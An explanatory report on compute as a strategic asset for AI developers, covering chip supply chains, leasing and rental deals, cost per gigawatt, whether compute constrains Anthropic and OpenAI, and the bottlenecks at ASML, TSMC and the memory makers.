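# Compute as a strategic asset for AI developers: chip supply, chip plants and the financing of very large capacity

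## What compute is and how AI developers obtain it

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, and the largest users now keep hundreds of thousands of them in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and their rivals want more compute than they can readily buy, so they secure it years ahead through chip orders, leases and rental contracts that can be worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer's compute limits how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve, so developers, their suppliers and some governments treat it as a strategic asset.

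### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer has to multiply and add many billions of times to answer a question. An ordinary processor is flexible but does only a handful of these operations at once, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the units deliver the weights fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) dominate the market, and the best-known alternatives are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips.

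Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres, lists three ways developers use these chips: to train models, experiment on them and deploy them. In training, the accelerators run the model over an enormous body of text and other data, measure its errors, adjust its weights slightly and repeat, for weeks or months. A large training run spreads one model over tens of thousands of accelerators. These exchange results at every step, so they need very fast links and usually sit close together. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test a change to the design or data before using it in a full training run.

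Inference means running a finished model for users. The accelerator processes the user's request and computes the answer one small piece, called a token, at a time. Unlike a training run, which ends, inference continues for as long as there are customers and grows with their usage. Users' requests don't depend on one another, so a developer can spread inference over many sites.

Most accelerators can do all of this work, and a developer can move them between uses, though a chip can't be used for research while it is serving customers. Some chips suit inference better than training, and Lior Prosor of the venture fund Deep33 says in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) that he expects Nvidia to lose some of the inference market.

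### From chip designer to AI developer

Nvidia designs the GPUs of its Rubin generation, which reached customers in 2026, but it owns no chip plant. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them as a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. A memory maker supplies the HBM. SK Hynix of South Korea has long been the largest supplier, and its rivals are Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins each processor and its memory into a single accelerator, a step called advanced packaging.

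Server builders, the largest of which is Foxconn of Taiwan, then mount the accelerators in racks with ordinary processors, network links and cooling. Nvidia's standard design has 72 GPUs to a rack. The racks go to a data centre, whose owner may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft), a neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out accelerators, such as CoreWeave) or a property and energy developer. The AI developer, such as OpenAI, is at the end of the chain.

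Shortages at several of these steps delay the steps that follow, and Nvidia pays to reserve supplies years in advance. Its supply and capacity commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to late October 2026, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

AI developers often use Nvidia chips without buying them directly from Nvidia. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Tom's Hardware attributes $60.1 billion of that to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to a group that includes AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Hyperscalers use some of the chips for their own models and rent out the rest, including to competing AI developers.

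After the racks are delivered, crews still have to assemble, connect and test them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that Nvidia hoped to cut the time between the equipment's arrival and its first paid output from four or five months to about one. He estimated that a three-month delay at a one-gigawatt site would postpone roughly $10 billion of revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Huang was promoting a product that shortens the wait, so the figure is part of a sales pitch, but idle chips do cost someone money, and who bears that cost depends on how the developer obtained them.

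### Owning, leasing and renting

A developer that owns its compute buys both the site and the chips. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee, and Google owns data centres that it fills partly with chips of its own design. The owner decides what runs and when, and pays no margin to a landlord or cloud company. It also bears the whole loss if the chips age faster than it planned or it has too few customers for its models. An owner with spare chips can rent them out, even to a rival. Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centres lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user.

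Under a lease, another company provides the land, the power supply and the bare building, or "shell", and the developer arranges for the accelerators. The largest current example is a campus in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centre there under a 20-year lease. OpenAI starts to pay only as finished capacity becomes available, so SB Energy bears much of the risk of late construction. Nvidia guarantees part of the payments. OpenAI will still owe rent long after the first chips are obsolete. The risk that the chips lose value falls on their owner, which may be the developer or a finance company that leases them to the developer. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it or a finance company will own the chips in Ohio.

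The third way is to rent accelerators as a cloud service. The cloud company owns the chips, owns or leases the building, and runs the machines, while the developer buys time on them. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Fortune, *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand*, 2025). On a short rental, the cloud company bears the risk that the chips will sit idle or become outdated. A contract as large as Anthropic's shifts much of that risk to the developer, which commits the money before it knows how much capacity it will need.

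Renters also have to pay the market price each time they renew a contract. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that customers who renewed multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, by then two generations old, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, as Observer reported. Companies that had bought Hoppers outright avoided that increase. If rates had fallen instead, the renters would have been better off, and the owners would have earned less from chips that were expensive to buy.

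Not every developer owns its computing sites. In its August 2026 post *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia argues that the leading AI laboratories are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit records can support, so they lack the standing to finance such sites alone. Nvidia wrote this to defend its guarantee for OpenAI, but the explanation fits the pattern of ownership. Google and SpaceXAI each have a large business outside AI models to draw on, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lease and rent.

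### Why deals come in gigawatts

A gigawatt of capacity means a data centre, or a group of them, that can draw one gigawatt of electrical power. That is enough for roughly 750,000 American homes, according to CNA.

Measuring compute in power instead of chips makes sense because the power supply outlasts the chips. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, whereas a grid connection takes years to obtain and then serves for decades. OpenAI signed for the Ohio site two years before the first building is due, and the chips for the later buildings may not exist yet. Power is also increasingly the first resource to run out. Nvidia now advertises its Rubin racks by output per unit of electricity, claiming about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its earlier Grace Blackwell racks. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reads this pitch as a sign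 that electricity has become the scarce resource. If the claim holds, an operator that replaces its old racks with new ones gets far more tokens from the same grid connection.

The largest AI data center in operation has a power capacity of about one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first among operating sites, at about 1,037 megawatts as of November. Colossus 2 follows at about 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

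The order of that list is uncertain. Epoch AI estimate power from visible cooling equipment or chip counts, and expect an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that range is about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The figures also count only IT power, which supplies the computing hardware. Total facility power includes cooling and other losses, and Epoch AI estimate it by default by multiplying IT power by 1.2 at hyperscalers' sites and by 1.4 elsewhere. With those defaults, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts and Colossus 2 about 1,320, which would reverse their order.

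Gigawatts also don't measure computing output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as the world's largest by AI computing capacity in a comparison from the same month, although New Carlisle has more power. This is probably because New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own chips and Colossus 2 runs on Nvidia's.

### What a gigawatt costs

Most estimates of the cost go back to Nvidia. Its August post on the Ohio campus gives two totals, one for the first 4.25 gigawatts there and one for everything OpenAI might install by 2030. Huang also said in August that the Vera Rubin platform could bring Nvidia more than $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt (Eastmoney, *黄仁勋：VeraRubin平台可为英伟达带来每吉瓦超400亿美元的营收*, 2026), and in October he gave a price for a complete facility. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Colossus 2 at its projected full size provides an outside check. Dividing dollars by gigawatts gives the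 following figures.

| Figure | Dollars | Capacity | Per gigawatt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, first phase (Nvidia) | $150–200 billion | 4.25 GW | $35–47 billion | Nvidia's sales, one generation of chips |
| OpenAI to 2030 (Nvidia) | about $600 billion | 16 GW | $37.5 billion | Nvidia's sales |
| Rubin platform (Eastmoney) | over $40 billion | 1 GW | over $40 billion | Nvidia's sales |
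| Complete facility (Asianet Newsable) | $50 billion | 1 GW | $50 billion | Land, power, building and all equipment |
| Colossus 2, projected (Epoch AI) | $58 billion | 1.53 GW | $38 billion | Estimated cost of the site |

The first three rows are revenue forecasts by a seller. They cover what Nvidia supplies, which in Ohio means GPUs, ordinary processors, networking and software, and they leave out the land, the building, the power plant and the cooling. Huang's $50 billion takes those in. Set against his "over $40 billion" for Nvidia's share, it leaves less than $10 billion per gigawatt for everything else, so at least four dollars in five would go to one supplier. (Both numbers are round and Huang gave them weeks apart, so the split is rough.)

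Nvidia's two totals are compatible, since $37.5 billion per gigawatt lies inside the Ohio range. The larger total includes orders that OpenAI had already placed, probably for older chips that earn Nvidia less per gigawatt, while the top of the Ohio range looks like a forecast for later generations. The $37.5 billion figure assumes that the $600 billion covers 16 gigawatts, but Nvidia mentions both 12 gigawatts of existing and planned commitments and a possible 16 just before giving that total. Cyprus Mail took it to mean 16, which is the better reading because at 12, Nvidia's sales alone would come to $50 billion per gigawatt, as much as Huang's price for a complete facility.

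The cost per gigawatt also depends on how a gigawatt is defined. Nvidia (2026) measures the Ohio campus in IT power. Under Epoch AI's default assumptions for cooling and losses, 4.25 gigawatts of IT power would need 5.1 to 6 gigawatts in total, so the same $200 billion would come to $34 billion to $39 billion per gigawatt. Colossus 2 is cheaper than Huang's complete facility, perhaps because SpaceXAI began filling it before Rubin shipped, though the error in Epoch AI's power estimates could explain much of the gap.

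A reasonable estimate is $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, with complete sites full of the newest Nvidia hardware at the upper end. This covers only one set of chips. Nvidia expects the Ohio site to go through several sets in 20 years, so the lifetime cost of a gigawatt is a multiple of the initial cost, even before electricity.

### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

Press reports often add up gigawatts of capacity at very different stages. Announced capacity is a plan a company has made public. Contracted capacity has a customer who has signed to pay for it, and operating capacity can run chips today.

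The Ohio campus shows how far announced and contracted capacity can exceed operating capacity. The announced figure is 8 gigawatts, but none of it is operating in early December 2026. OpenAI has signed an agreement for about 8 gigawatts, so that capacity counts as contracted. However, OpenAI also says that development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing, and the rent on each part starts only when that part is ready. Nvidia's guarantee supports the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on the remaining 3.75. The first 0.8 gigawatts are expected in 2028, and construction is due to last until 2032.

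Researchers treat announced projects in different ways. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) looks at more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts that companies have announced since early 2021, and compares each one's progress with its original plans. Epoch AI excludes a planned site until construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. The largest project that meets these criteria is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which is projected to reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. That is less than a third of the capacity that OpenAI and SB Energy have announced for Ohio.

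## When compute is the binding constraint

Developers often describe compute as their bottleneck. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September 2026 that finding enough of it was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Such a remark may mean only that compute is expensive and Anthropic wants more. It is a stronger claim that compute is the binding constraint, and much of the usual evidence for that claim also fits other explanations.

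### A test for a binding constraint

A binding constraint is the only input that would raise output if a little more of it were added. In a bakery with one oven, idle bakers and a queue at the door, the oven is the binding constraint, because the bakery could make more bread with a second oven but not with another baker. An AI developer's main inputs are compute, staff, data and algorithms, and compute is the binding constraint if one more unit of it would raise revenue or research output with the other three unchanged.

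Almost any developer could find some use for a free accelerator, so having a use for more compute doesn't show that compute is the binding constraint. A better test uses what economists call the shadow price, which is the extra profit a company would make from one more unit of an input, before paying for it. A company that can buy freely keeps buying compute until the shadow price falls to the market price. Compute may then be its largest cost without being the binding constraint. Compute is binding if its shadow price stays above the market price because nobody will deliver more at that price. Evidence of this would be a developer turning away work that would have paid for the chips, or paying well over the usual price to get chips sooner.

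Whether compute is the binding constraint also depends on the period. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. So in any one quarter, it has to work mostly with what it ordered the year before. Over several years, suppliers can build more of everything that compute requires.

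### Rationing at Anthropic in spring 2026

Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* doubled most users' allowance outside the busiest weekday hours from 13 to 28 March. On 26 March, Anthropic tightened the limits for the busy hours, so that free users and Pro and Max subscribers would use up their five-hour session allowance faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Their weekly allowance stayed the same. The change affected around 7% of users, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*. Some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained of reaching the limit within 30 to 35 minutes, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

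The timing fits a shortage of capacity better than a plan to save money. Anthropic could have spent less on subscribers by cutting the weekly allowance, but it instead moved usage from busy hours to hours when it had spare accelerators. Not every complaint came from scarcity, though. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic told users that cache misses were a likely reason for sessions running out too soon. A cache stores the processed text of a long conversation, and after a miss the accelerator has to process the whole conversation again.

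Anthropic's next step is harder to interpret. On 4 April it stopped subscribers from using their flat monthly plans to run third-party tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source program through which a model can work on tasks almost without a break. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason, but The Decoder saw a pricing problem: a flat fee can't cover a customer whose software never stops. The Next Web (2026) called the change the end of a subsidy and put the increase in some users' costs at up to 50 times. Subscribers could carry on with the same tools if they paid for the extra usage. A company with no capacity left would have had to refuse them at any price, so the cut-off shows mainly that the old price was too low. (Charging by use is also a sensible way to ration something scarce, which is why the two explanations are hard to separate.)

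In May, Anthropic contracted for all the capacity of Colossus 1. It announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the deal would add more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. In the same announcement, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans and ended the peak-hour reduction in those limits for Pro and Max. This was close to an experiment, because Anthropic's staff, data and algorithms can hardly have changed much in those weeks. Compute must therefore have been what held usage down.

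Higher usage doesn't necessarily mean higher revenue, since subscribers on flat plans pay nothing extra for use within their limits. But Anthropic also raised limits for its Opus models on its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude and typically pay for by the token. If these customers had been reaching the old limits, Anthropic had been turning away paid work. It may also have raised some limits to compete with OpenAI, which had reset the usage limits of its rival programming tool, Codex, just after Anthropic tightened its own limits.

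Anthropic eased its compute shortage by contracting for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The price is $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026. Anthropic probably values extra compute very highly, since it added a contract of this size at short notice.

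### Signs that are harder to interpret

OpenAI's executives spoke of a "severe shortage" of compute in January 2026, when the company agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of capacity from the chip maker Cerebras, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems*. In Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman predicted that there would not be enough compute. These statements are weak evidence, because a company that is raising money for data centres benefits from talk of shortage. The Cerebras contract, worth more than $10 billion, is better evidence. Even so, OpenAI had enough spare compute in March to reset Codex limits on all plans so that users could try new plugins, which suggests that the shortage didn't restrict all its products equally.

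A shortage of accelerators should push up their rental prices. Feedbagel's *AI compute crisis* links to a report of a 48% rise in two months, but Feedbagel is an aggregator and also carries the opposite argument, that companies are buying far more capacity than they need. Hoarding would raise rents too, even though an extra chip would add nothing to a hoarder's output. Renewals of old Hopper rentals at up to twice the original rate are more convincing evidence of a shortage, because rents normally fall as chips age and a customer who only wanted a reserve would be more likely to buy new chips. However, that figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips.

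Delayed or withheld products are the weakest sign of a compute shortage because they can have other causes. OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, in the same week that Anthropic tightened its limits. A developer might close a video service to free up chips, or because the service was losing money. Safety concerns can also delay products. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in August 2026 and again in September, both times because of safety, not a chip shortage. Anthropic disclosed in October that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. More chips don't help the paused work during such a delay, though the developer can still use them to serve customers.

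### Whether more compute brings more capability and revenue

The argument that compute is the binding constraint has four premises: capability and revenue rise with compute, demand exceeds capacity, supply can't grow quickly, and nothing can replace chips. If any of these is false, the shortage matters less or won't last.

Past trends support the first premise. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The models have improved throughout that period. According to 3DTested, OpenAI has told investors that its revenue scales with its compute. But revenue also pays for compute, so the two would rise together even if the compute did little to bring in customers.

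Over shorter periods, revenue and compute can diverge widely. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were 300% higher, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Compute alone can't explain such a rise in revenue, and better models, cheaper serving and higher prices probably account for much of the rest. Compute and model quality don't always match across companies either. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet in autumn 2026 the AI writer Zvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available.

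Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5. This is another piece of evidence that compute matters less than the premise requires, but it is weak because the final training run uses only a small part of all the compute behind a model.

### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research spending on compute at OpenAI and at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that face US export controls on chips. Most of the rest goes to experiments and to work that never reaches a released model. A developer can therefore use more compute for research overall even if its final training run is smaller.

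Anthropic's prospectus has the most detailed recent figures on the split between research and customers. Tom's Hardware used them to estimate where the money went.

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
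| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Anthropic limited its subscribers' usage during a half-year in which about two-thirds of its compute spending went to research and internal use. It describes its compute as one resource shared by all its work. A company that divides such a resource well moves chips between uses until one more chip would be worth the same in any of them. Anthropic must therefore have expected its research to be worth at least as much as the business it gave up by rationing. Some of the peak-hour shortage was probably unavoidable, because moving a training run off its chips every weekday morning would be wasteful, but part of it resulted from how Anthropic chose to prioritize its work.

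Anthropic doesn't disclose how it makes that choice, and its split between inference and other uses of compute isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Both sell models through cloud companies. Anthropic counts all of that revenue as its own and pays for the compute, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, counted only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. With the same volume of cloud sales, inference would therefore appear to take a larger share of compute at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

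### Whether demand has outrun capacity

Anthropic states in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the statement deserves more weight than a conference remark, although a company selling shares also benefits from reporting unmet demand. The economics support the claim. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. If more customers were waiting, spending another dollar to serve them would have been worthwhile even if it earned far less than that average.

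The shortage also seems to extend beyond Anthropic. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate trends in the world's inference capacity and find that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. But demand depends on price, and a subscriber who runs an agent all night on a flat fee may run it very little when paying by the token.

By the third quarter, it was less clear that compute was Anthropic's binding constraint. The company spent $5 billion on short-term compute that quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), though this may include some of the SpaceX contract. Short-term capacity usually costs more per unit, and Anthropic buys it when demand exceeds what it has already ordered, so the purchase suggests that λ was above p. But growth slowed as costs jumped (Nolan, 2026,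 *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue rose 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, after more than doubling the quarter before.

Zvi attributes the slowdown mainly to the practical quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals' at the time. If he is right, better models would have raised revenue more than extra chips did. Even if the short-term compute had produced the whole $5.4 billion increase in quarterly revenue, that increase would barely have covered the compute's cost. Anthropic may have used much of the capacity for research that will bring returns later, so the figures don't prove that it bought too much. But they are stronger evidence that compute was the binding constraint in spring than in summer.

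### How quickly supply can grow

Builders face shortages that they can solve only slowly with money. Brown blames a lack of power and labour. TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner that is building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete for electricians with the owners of a football stadium. Both companies eventually asked the local union for travelling electricians, at extra cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, named memory as the component in short supply.

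Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that the two companies, with their gigawatt projects running late, have looked for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts. A site that small provides 2% or 3% of a gigawatt, and each one needs its own contract and crew. A developer would be unlikely to take that trouble if it could get large blocks of capacity on time.

Still, supply is growing fast compared with almost any other industry. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, according to a New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express, that cited people with knowledge of the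 company's plans.

A single developer can also increase its compute faster than the world's total grows by taking compute from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest served other companies, and a developer willing to pay enough can bid for some of it. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 got it 300 megawatts within a month because another company had already built the capacity. The limit for one developer is therefore often the price it's willing to pay, while the industry as a whole is limited by what factories and construction crews can deliver.

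Money may be the scarcer input. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, reports a growing concern that there may not be enough capital for every company's plans. If capital were the binding constraint, a developer offered more chips would have to decline them. Anthropic isn't in that position yet. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from the company's building programme that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion, mostly to compute, which is almost seven times those holdings, so capital could become the constraint if its revenue disappoints.

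### Efficiency as a substitute for chips

Better algorithms can substitute for extra chips. The compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 a year, depending on the estimate. At the low estimate, a training run that needs 30,000 accelerators today would need 10,000 next year, and at the high one it would need 500. For inference, Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. These ranges are too wide to show precisely how many chips efficiency gains can replace, but even the low figures are larger than the 2.6-fold annual growth in the world's AI compute.

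A developer can't rely on efficiency to catch a rival that uses the same methods. Suppose capability depends on effective compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer that triples its efficiency and buys no chips triples its effective compute. If its rival also triples its efficiency and increases its number of chips fivefold, the rival's effective compute grows 15-fold. Efficiency can therefore replace chips for a developer that wants to reach today's level of capability next year, but it helps much less if the developer wants to be ahead by then.

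Compute also helps developers find efficiency gains. Researchers at the frontier have many plausible ideas and need large experiments to learn which work at scale. Epoch AI compares OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, whose compute budgets are roughly a tenth as large, and suggests that developers further behind can skip much of this work by watching the leaders.

The strength of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fits this explanation. Epoch AI found in May that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. It also found that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. If frontier developers' enormous budgets give them a lead of only four months, compute protects them less than their spending would suggest, though four months can still be worth a great deal when a leading developer earns $17 billion in a quarter. Customers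 satisfied with the capabilities of a few months ago can use an open model instead. Frontier developers can't, because they have to keep finding out what works before anyone else does.

### Whether efficiency lowers or raises demand for compute

When each task needs less compute, total demand for compute falls only if the number of tasks grows more slowly than efficiency. If the number of tasks grows faster, demand rises, which economists call a rebound. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor e, the price per task falls in proportion, and customers respond with elasticity ε. The number of tasks is then multiplied by e^ε, and total compute by e^(ε − 1). With a threefold gain in efficiency and an elasticity of 2, customers run nine times as many tasks and demand for compute triples. With an elasticity of 0.5, they run about 1.7 times as many tasks and demand falls by about 40%.

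So far, demand has risen even as the cost of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year during this period. Anthropic also reported that a group of customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending roughly $900 by September 2026.

This is consistent with a strong rebound but doesn't prove one, because the models also became more capable over the same year. Customers may have spent more because Claude could do new kinds of work, not because the old kinds had become cheaper. To separate these effects, a developer would have to cut the price of an unchanged model and measure how much more its customers used. Anthropic's latest reductions don't provide that test because they came with a new model, Opus 5.5, which the company says lowered the cost per task by about 40% in September.

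## Where the supply of AI chips is limited

Each step in producing AI compute, from chipmaking machines to grid connections, takes months or years to expand, and several depend on only one to three suppliers.

### The machines that print the chips

Chipmakers build an accelerator's processor layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects each layer's pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026).

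ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans about 65 for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It intends to expand capacity by 30% in 2027 and may do so again in 2028, which would allow roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In October it said even this wouldn't fully meet demand. ASML is already taking orders for 2028, and some customers have asked about 2029 and 2030. Those customers also make chips for phones and PCs, and Terafab, the chip plant that Tesla and SpaceX plan, would add to the queue.

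No rival to ASML is close to selling an EUV machine. ASML and its partners worked on the technology for about two decades before chipmakers used it in volume production, and a newcomer would have to develop its own mirrors and light sources. In the short run, most of the extra capacity may come from making the machines faster. A model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, and ASML sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own. These upgrades add capacity much sooner than a new plant would.

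### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC uses these machines to make the processors for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Zavier Wong of the trading platform eToro says every leading AI chip still goes through TSMC's factories (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). The company plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and expects its spending to keep rising (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It has nearly 25 building projects under way around the world (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). It also expects to more than double capacity for its newest process, the 2-nanometre family, in 2027 (聯合新聞網, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, 2026).

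Investment in new chip plants takes a long time to increase supply. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, Taiwan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. The building for its second plant in Arizona is already complete, but TSMC still has to install the machines and does not expect production until the third quarter of 2027.

Samsung and Intel also run advanced plants, but a chip designer that wants to move a design there from TSMC has to adapt it to the new process, test it and wait for the share of working chips to improve. Samsung may also lack room, since it expects demand for its foundry processes of 8 nanometres and below to far exceed capacity in 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*. These limits make it hard for customers to bargain with TSMC. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge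 strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert its power increasingly openly in its October earnings call.

### Memory

HBM is made of stacked DRAM dies, usually 12 in the current generation, HBM4. DRAM is the working memory in every computer and phone. Three companies make almost all HBM. SK Hynix has almost half the market, according to data from the bank Nomura cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). However, the research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*.

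SK Hynix (2026) expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. It told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026) reports. Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027 and expects the market to stay tight through 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026).

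These claims call for some caution. SK Hynix counts volumes it is still negotiating as "sold out", and its signed long-term contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It also says customers want more than twice the HBM it can supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). But during a shortage, buyers often ask several suppliers for the same parts, so adding up their requests can exaggerate demand.

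Both companies are expanding. SK Hynix will bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 and expects the first phase of a new site at Yongin to be in full operation in 2027. Samsung has raised investment in its chip division by 62% this year, to 76.8 trillion won. But 이 reports that Kim Jae-june of Samsung's memory business said the increase in spending planned for 2027 would add little output in 2028. Kim cited the time from starting a plant to finishing its first wafers, and longer waits for equipment.

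New generations of HBM also need more manufacturing capacity. Samsung says that HBM4E and HBM5 will have larger dies and many more layers of metal wiring (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). Each wafer used for HBM therefore displaces a growing amount of ordinary DRAM. Export controls keep Chinese memory makers, the obvious new entrants, from buying EUV machines.

### Packaging and racks

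TSMC's packaging process, called CoWoS, places the processor dies and the HBM side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring. TSMC says demand for CoWoS remains strong and promises enough capacity. Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the area a lithography machine can cover in one exposure, and is developing others nine and 14 times that area.

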